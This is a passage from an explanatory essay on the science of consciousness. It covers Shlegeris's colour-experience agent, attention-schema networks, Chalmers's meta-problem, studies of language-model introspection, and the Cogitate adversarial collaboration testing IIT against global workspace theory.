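Buck Shlegeris, a programmer, wrote a small program of the kind described in the first step. Muehlhauser (2017) describes it in *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness*. A user can type a command to tell the agent that it has "experienced" a colour or to ask it a question. Each colour is a number from 0 to 255, and the numbers form a circle, so 255 is next to 0. The agent stores the numbers in memory in the order it receives them.

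To answer a question, the agent passes its knowledge to the theorem prover Z3 as a list of axioms. These include the differences between the colours but not the colours' own numbers, so Z3 can work out whether the first colour was the same as the sixth, or whether it was closer to the second or the third. If the user asks whether the fourth colour was number 20, the agent answers "I don't know", even though the number is in its memory. It gives this answer when Z3 finds both a statement and its negation consistent with the axioms.

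The agent can also address the old philosophical puzzle of whether one person's red could be another person's green. When the user asks whether two agents must have the same experience of a given hue, it answers that their experiences could be the same or different. It reaches this conclusion from a single belief, that other agents experience the same relations between colours as it does. Suppose one agent's numbers for three colours are 20, 40 and 170, and a second agent's are 120, 140 and 14, which are the same numbers moved 100 places around the circle. The distances between the colours are the same for both agents, so nothing either of them knows could reveal the difference.

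The agent contains two of the four GDAK ideas. Its hidden numbers work like Drescher's gensyms, although Muehlhauser mainly credits Chalmers's similar 1990 proposal. The agent also uses Kammerer's theory to conclude that it can be wrong about the world but not about its own experiences. Armstrong's idea is missing because Shlegeris couldn't express it directly in Z3's logic, which can't describe an agent's own steps of reasoning, such as going from failing to notice something to noticing its absence. The agent also lacks an attention schema because it stores whatever the user types and so has no attention to model.

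The agent's answers about colour are more impressive than its judgment that it can't be wrong about its experiences. The ignorance in those answers follows from the agent's design, whereas Shlegeris supplied the axioms that imply the judgment. Muehlhauser admits that the agent would illustrate illusionism better if this judgment were clearly mistaken, but he and Shlegeris decided not to do the extra work that would have required.

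Muehlhauser didn't claim much for the result. He didn't think the agent was close to meriting moral concern or that it gave critics of illusionism a compelling answer. He speculated that a series of more elaborate agents might eventually do so, if researchers could no longer name a feature of human consciousness that the latest one lacked. But he also became less optimistic about the approach:

- Much of the code did nothing to explain consciousness and was only there to make the theorem prover work.
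- He had guessed that programming a proposed mechanism would reveal something interesting about it perhaps 20% of the time. He lowered that estimate.
- Three or even five mechanisms wouldn't be enough to show what he hoped to show, and an explanation of ten would be so long that hardly anyone would read it.
- The work needed career specialists in consciousness.

He and Shlegeris therefore stopped, though the funder would consider paying a better-qualified team. The philosopher Keith Frankish had already doubted that such programs would help settle which beings matter morally. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Keith Frankish, January 24, 2017* (2017), he says that people's moral intuitions probably depend on a program's internal and external behavior rather than the low-level details of its code.

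### Attention schemas in neural networks

Graziano's group has since built the part that Shlegeris left out. In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) trained a network to play a catching game in which it had to follow a moving object with a "spotlight" of attention. The network learned the game when it had a simple model of its own spotlight. Its performance fell sharply if the researchers disabled the model after training. If they removed the model before training, the network struggled to learn at all, although in principle it still had enough information to do so.

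Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing components of the attention schema theory in artificial neural networks*, studied cooperation between networks. Networks with an attention schema were better at classifying what other networks were attending to, and their own attention was easier for others to classify. Pairs of these networks also did better at painting a scene together, a task that required them to predict each other. Simply making the networks more complex didn't produce the same gains.

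These results support Graziano's claim that a model of attention is useful, which would help explain why brains evolved one. The experiments don't test whether such a model leads a system to claim awareness, because none of these networks makes claims about itself.

### The meta-problem

Muehlhauser's project assumes illusionism, which most philosophers reject. Chalmers described much the same task in a way those philosophers could accept. The hard problem is to explain why physical processes come with experience at all, and his "meta-problem" is to explain why people *think* there is a hard problem. A solution to the meta-problem can't mention consciousness and has to use other terms, such as neurons, computations or evolution. Illusionists can treat the solution as an account of how the illusion arises, and people who think experience is real and non-physical can treat it as an account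 of how they come to describe it.

Chalmers mentions the Shlegeris agent as the only computational work of this kind that he knows of. He calls it very simple, with obvious limitations, but thinks it suggests a research programme. The agent lacks the two intuitions he considers most central, that consciousness is hard to explain and that it isn't physical. It does reproduce another intuition on his list of what needs explaining, that someone else's red might be green.

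A solution could support an argument for illusionism. If people's belief in consciousness can be fully explained without mentioning consciousness, it would be a strange coincidence if the belief were true. Chalmers answers that an explanation can depend on something it doesn't mention. A physicist could explain people's beliefs about tables in terms of particles, without using the word "table", but the particles make up tables and the beliefs are true. Experience might likewise carry out the processes that the explanation describes. He concedes that some sense of coincidence remains, because the same explanation would seem to work just as well for a being without experience.

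Chalmers's main argument against the strong form of illusionism, on which there is no experience at all, is that people sometimes feel pain. Explaining why they say so doesn't make the pain go away. The illusionist replies that obvious claims can be false, and that illusionism predicts that people will find this one obvious. Chalmers agrees that it does, but his evidence is the pain itself, not the fact that he finds it obvious that he is in pain. The illusionist doesn't accept that evidence, so the two sides end up repeating their arguments.

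White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn’t Getting Any Easier*, argues that work on the meta-problem won't break this deadlock. Dualists, those who identify experience with brain processes, and those who deny that experience exists can each give a workable account of why humans find consciousness puzzling. White sees no way to tell which account is correct without first taking a position on the hard problem. If so, even a complete GDAK program that predicted every human report would be compatible with all three views. It could still help Muehlhauser with his original question about animals, because he already assumes functionalism.

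### Machines that already talk about experience

Language models have removed one of the obstacles that Muehlhauser expected, since they can discuss the redness of red as fluently as most people. But they learned to write from human text, so they could be repeating what people say about experience without having anything similar to report. Researchers can investigate this by testing whether a model's statements about itself depend on what is happening inside it. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added the activity pattern for a particular concept to a model's processing and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*,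 tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. They found no evidence that a model's answers about its own knowledge reflected that knowledge any better than a very similar model's answers would. Lindsey's result suggests that some self-reports have an internal cause, but noticing an added concept is very different from noticing an experience. Chalmers had already concluded from the Shlegeris agent that a machine's statements about consciousness are weak evidence that it is conscious, since a program that almost nobody considers conscious can reproduce some of what people say on the subject.

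## Adversarial collaborations between rival theories

Muehlhauser wanted his neutral party to check each theory's list of predictions with that theory's advocates and critics. Researchers have mostly tested their own theories in their own way, and both this idea and his wish for better studies respond to that problem.

Most of the studies in ConTraSt, a database of published experiments released in 2022, mention only one theory, and most interpret their results in the light of a theory afterwards instead of setting out to test a prediction. A computer program given only a study's methods could predict which theory the study supported with about 80% accuracy. One likely reason is that some methods favour certain brain areas. For instance, participants who have to report what they see also have to make decisions and remember things, which involves the frontal areas that workspace theory emphasises.

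In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment, what each theory predicts and what would count as failure. This makes it harder to explain away a bad result. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two colleagues published an early example in 2001, 16 years before Muehlhauser's report. The Templeton World Charity Foundation now funds a series of such projects on consciousness.

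### The Cogitate experiment

The first project in the series, Cogitate, compared IIT with global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), the neural version of workspace theory. The Cogitate Consortium dates its start to a planning meeting in Seattle in March 2018. Tononi, Koch and Melanie Boly represented IIT, and Dehaene represented GNWT. They helped work out the predictions, which the team registered in advance with criteria for passing and failing. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*. Researchers committed to neither theory were to collect and analyse the data, although Boly also headed one of the sites that recorded from patients.

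The results came out in *Nature* seven years after the Seattle meeting. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, describe 256 people who did the same task while the team recorded their brain activity in one of three ways:

- 120 people lay in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow. It shows where activity happens but is slow.
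- 102 people had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up magnetic fields outside the head. It is fast but less exact about location.
- 34 epilepsy patients already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons. These are fast and exact, but they only cover the places where surgeons put them.

The team used a third of the fMRI and MEG data to settle its analysis methods, then applied them to the rest.

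Participants watched a series of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each image faced left, right or forward and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants had to press a button whenever they saw one of two targets. In some blocks, the targets were a particular face and a particular object, so the letters and shapes weren't relevant to the task. In other blocks, the roles were reversed. If a pattern of brain activity appears whether or not the image is relevant, it probably isn't due to the task.

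Earlier experiments usually compared images that people saw with images they missed. Here every image was easy to see, so supporters of a theory couldn't blame a failed prediction on a faint stimulus.

| Question | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what the person sees? | Mainly the back of the cortex | The prefrontal cortex as well | Both areas revealed the category, but only the back clearly revealed orientation |
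| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image, at the back | A burst in prefrontal cortex when the image appears and another when it disappears | Some lasting activity at the back; a prefrontal burst only at the start |
| Which regions synchronise? | Visual areas with one another, throughout | Prefrontal cortex with visual areas, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory |

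#### Where the content is

The team trained a program to tell from the recordings whether someone was looking at a face or an object. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With data from implanted electrodes, the program was right more than 95% of the time using activity from the back of the cortex and about 70% of the time using prefrontal activity. Trained on images that didn't matter for the task, it also worked on images that did. GNWT therefore passed an important test, because some of its critics had suspected that prefrontal activity only reflects the task.

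The program did much worse at decoding detail from prefrontal cortex. It identified which way a face was turned about 95% of the time using activity from the back of the cortex (guessing would give 33%), but did no better than chance using prefrontal activity recorded with electrodes or fMRI. Its accuracy with prefrontal MEG data was 35%, and even that small signal may have leaked in from other regions. The team also found no prefrontal activity that distinguished which particular face or object a person was looking at. Ferrante and colleagues suggest that prefrontal cortex may broadcast only some of what people experience, such as categories. GNWT would then need another explanation for how the rest becomes conscious.

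This result was only weak evidence for IIT. IIT correctly predicted that adding prefrontal data wouldn't help the program, but GNWT predicted this too, because a broadcast only repeats information. Everyone had also agreed beforehand that the test wasn't critical for IIT, which is about the information a system has for itself, not what an observer can extract from it.

#### How long it lasts

Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex recorded activity that lasted as long as the image, but that was enough for IIT to pass. Of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces, 8 showed this sustained activity, and most of the others recorded a brief burst at the start. Information about which object a person saw persisted, but information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, even though the face was still visible and hadn't turned.

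According to GNWT, the workspace doesn't need lasting activity. It ignites when an image appears, stores the content silently, and ignites again when a blank screen replaces the image. But none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts at the predicted times, though 123 responded when the image appeared. The method could evidently detect a double burst, because it found ten in visual cortex. Ferrante and colleagues consider the missing second burst the most serious challenge to GNWT. The image's disappearance is an obvious change in what someone sees, so the workspace should have registered it somehow.

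#### Which regions synchronise

A person who sees a face also sees its contours and position. IIT's supporters therefore expected the areas that respond to faces to synchronise with early visual areas, which process such details, for as long as the face was visible. They expected this synchrony in the gamma band, a range of fast rhythms closely linked to neurons' firing. The team found only brief synchrony at slower frequencies, and most of it was a by-product of the initial response to the image. This is the most direct challenge to IIT, because under IIT the connections within a network help to determine the experience.

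The same measure didn't support GNWT either. The team then tried another measure, which tracks whether the strength of activity in two regions rises and falls together. In recordings from implanted electrodes, this measure showed brief links between prefrontal cortex and the areas that respond to faces and objects, at the time GNWT predicted. That result is weaker evidence because the team added the measure after the agreed one had supported neither theory. The result against IIT is also inconclusive, because only 12 electrodes were in early visual areas, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex.

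### How each side replied

Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and printed replies from both sides in a supplement. Boly, Koch and Tononi (2025) argue that the results support IIT's overall claim that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness. They attribute the missing synchrony to sparse electrodes and suggest that it may occur at slower frequencies. They also point out that the team had planned to include only electrodes with sustained activity but found too few, so the final analysis included others that were less relevant to IIT.

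The complaint about electrodes is reasonable. The suggestion about slower frequencies is less convincing, because the synchrony the team found there was also brief. The experiment couldn't show that the back of the cortex is *sufficient*, since it only recorded activity and the participants' prefrontal cortex was working normally throughout.

Dehaene (2025) emphasises that prefrontal cortex did ignite, for about a fifth of a second, even for images irrelevant to the task. He isn't surprised that finer details were hard to find there, because he thinks prefrontal cortex spreads its code over millions of intermingled neurons, while each electrode pools the activity of tens of thousands. He also argues that any physiologist would have expected IIT's success, since visual areas respond while an image is on the screen even under anaesthesia, and GNWT treats that response as unconscious.

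According to Dehaene, the second burst may have been missing because people noticed each image and then started thinking about something else. They may never have become conscious of the image disappearing, since that told them nothing useful. If he's right, the activity at the back of the cortex lasted longer than the experience and no longer counts in IIT's favour. But Dehaene had helped to plan the experiment, which relied on the assumption that participants saw each image for as long as it was there. A separate memory test confirmed that people were conscious of the images but didn't show for how long. Dehaene proposes asking participants how long they were conscious of each image, and making the disappearance more interesting, for example by having the object slip behind a screen.

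The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) attributes the field's "current impasse" to a similar but broader assumption, that waking life is a stream of conscious representations.

### The bet and the pseudoscience dispute

In 1998, Koch bet Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. The Cogitate team presented its findings at a conference in New York in June 2023, as the bet's deadline arrived, and Koch conceded. Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness* describes the findings as supporting his concession. Both men had helped to plan the experiment. The bet was only about which brain activity accompanies experience, so Chalmers could have lost it without changing his mind about the hard problem.

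In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that presented it as a leading theory that had done well in a serious test, and argued that the experiment hadn't tested the theory's core ideas. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* calls this period "a particularly low point". In 2025, *Nature Neuroscience* published a longer version of the case, which argued that IIT's core claims can't be tested even in principle. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the real disagreement was between two paradigms: their critics', which starts from computation and function, and IIT's, which starts from experience.

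The Cogitate experiment partly supports the critics. Nobody calculated Φ for anyone's brain, and Dehaene complains that the experiment left IIT's mathematics untested. But Ferrante and colleagues say that the computational core of GNWT is also hard to test directly. Instead, they tested claims by each theory's supporters about where in the brain its mechanism is. IIT's prediction about synchrony was risky and turned out wrong, which is not typical of pseudoscience. Supporters of either theory could still change their claims about the brain and keep the theory's core, so the failed prediction doesn't answer the complaint that IIT's mathematics went untested.

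### The other projects

Cogitate's second experiment should help address Dehaene's objection that nobody can tell which activity was conscious. The Cogitate Consortium's *Overview of COGITATE* describes a video game in which images appear in the background. Players are sometimes too absorbed to notice them, so the team can compare seen and unseen images without making any fainter. The team was still finalising the experiment when the first results came out in 2025, according to a press release on idw, a German science news service.

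*Methodological issues in consciousness research* noted in September 2025 that Cogitate was the only project in the series to have published results. One of the projects that had not yet published compares higher-order theories with first-order theories, according to which a perception can be conscious without the mind representing itself as having it.

Another project, INTREPID, compares IIT with two theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. One of its experiments tests IIT's claim that the brain's wiring can warp experienced space, by checking whether space seems distorted around the blind spot. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, from January 2026, describes the experiment, whose results are still to come. The INTREPID teams plan to combine the evidence from all their experiments using Bayesian statistics, which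 measure how strongly each result favours one theory over another. Cogitate had no such method, and Ferrante and colleagues say the field urgently needs one.

*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, February 2026) describes a plan to compare the two theories in monkeys and mice. Researchers can interfere with an animal's brain in ways they couldn't with a healthy person's, so they could find out whether an area is necessary for consciousness or merely active during it. Boly, Koch and Tononi predict that people would still see faces if their prefrontal cortex were switched off, whereas GNWT suggests that they wouldn't. But animals can't describe what they see, so researchers have to infer it from behaviour.

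### What the method can show

These projects mostly test where and when brain activity matches the content of experience. They don't test how a mechanism produces experience, or how it leads people to talk about experience. Even if the second burst had appeared in prefrontal cortex when GNWT predicted, Muehlhauser's questions about the theory would still have had no answer. The blind-spot experiment goes further than Cogitate in one respect, because it tests a prediction, based on the brain's wiring, about how something will look.

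A shared test also forces compromises. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, an INTREPID paper, points out that rival theories often try to explain different things. An experiment that suits one theory may have little to do with another. Supporters of the second theory then need extra assumptions to make any prediction, and may have little confidence in it. The tests can end up addressing the theories' peripheral claims instead of their central ones.

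Several theories may also predict the same activity. Some higher-order theories, for example, also hold that prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience, so Cogitate's findings count against them too. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that the main problem is the limits on what researchers can measure, rather than the vagueness of the theories, which people usually blame. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports that in *Neuron* that October, the neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen concluded that grand theories of consciousness had not proved their worth.

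The best defence of adversarial collaboration is that the number of theories needs to be reduced. According to Quanta Magazine's *What a contest of consciousness theories really proved* (2023), the funder meant the series to start an "overdue winnowing" of theories. An explanation of how a workspace makes people report experiences isn't much use if the brain has no such workspace, so it makes sense to check the anatomy first. Cogitate also found specific failures in both theories that their supporters will have to explain.

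Adversarial collaborations are slow to eliminate theories, however. Cogitate took seven years to publish a test of two theories, and neither side gave up its theory. PsyPost mentions a 2022 review that listed 22 theories based on brain biology, and a broader 2024 count that found more than 200. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* argues that testing them a few at a time is unworkable, especially because theorists can revise a theory faster than anyone can test it. The approach would be more practical if each experiment ruled out a claim that many theories share, such as the claim that prefrontal cortex represents everything a person sees.
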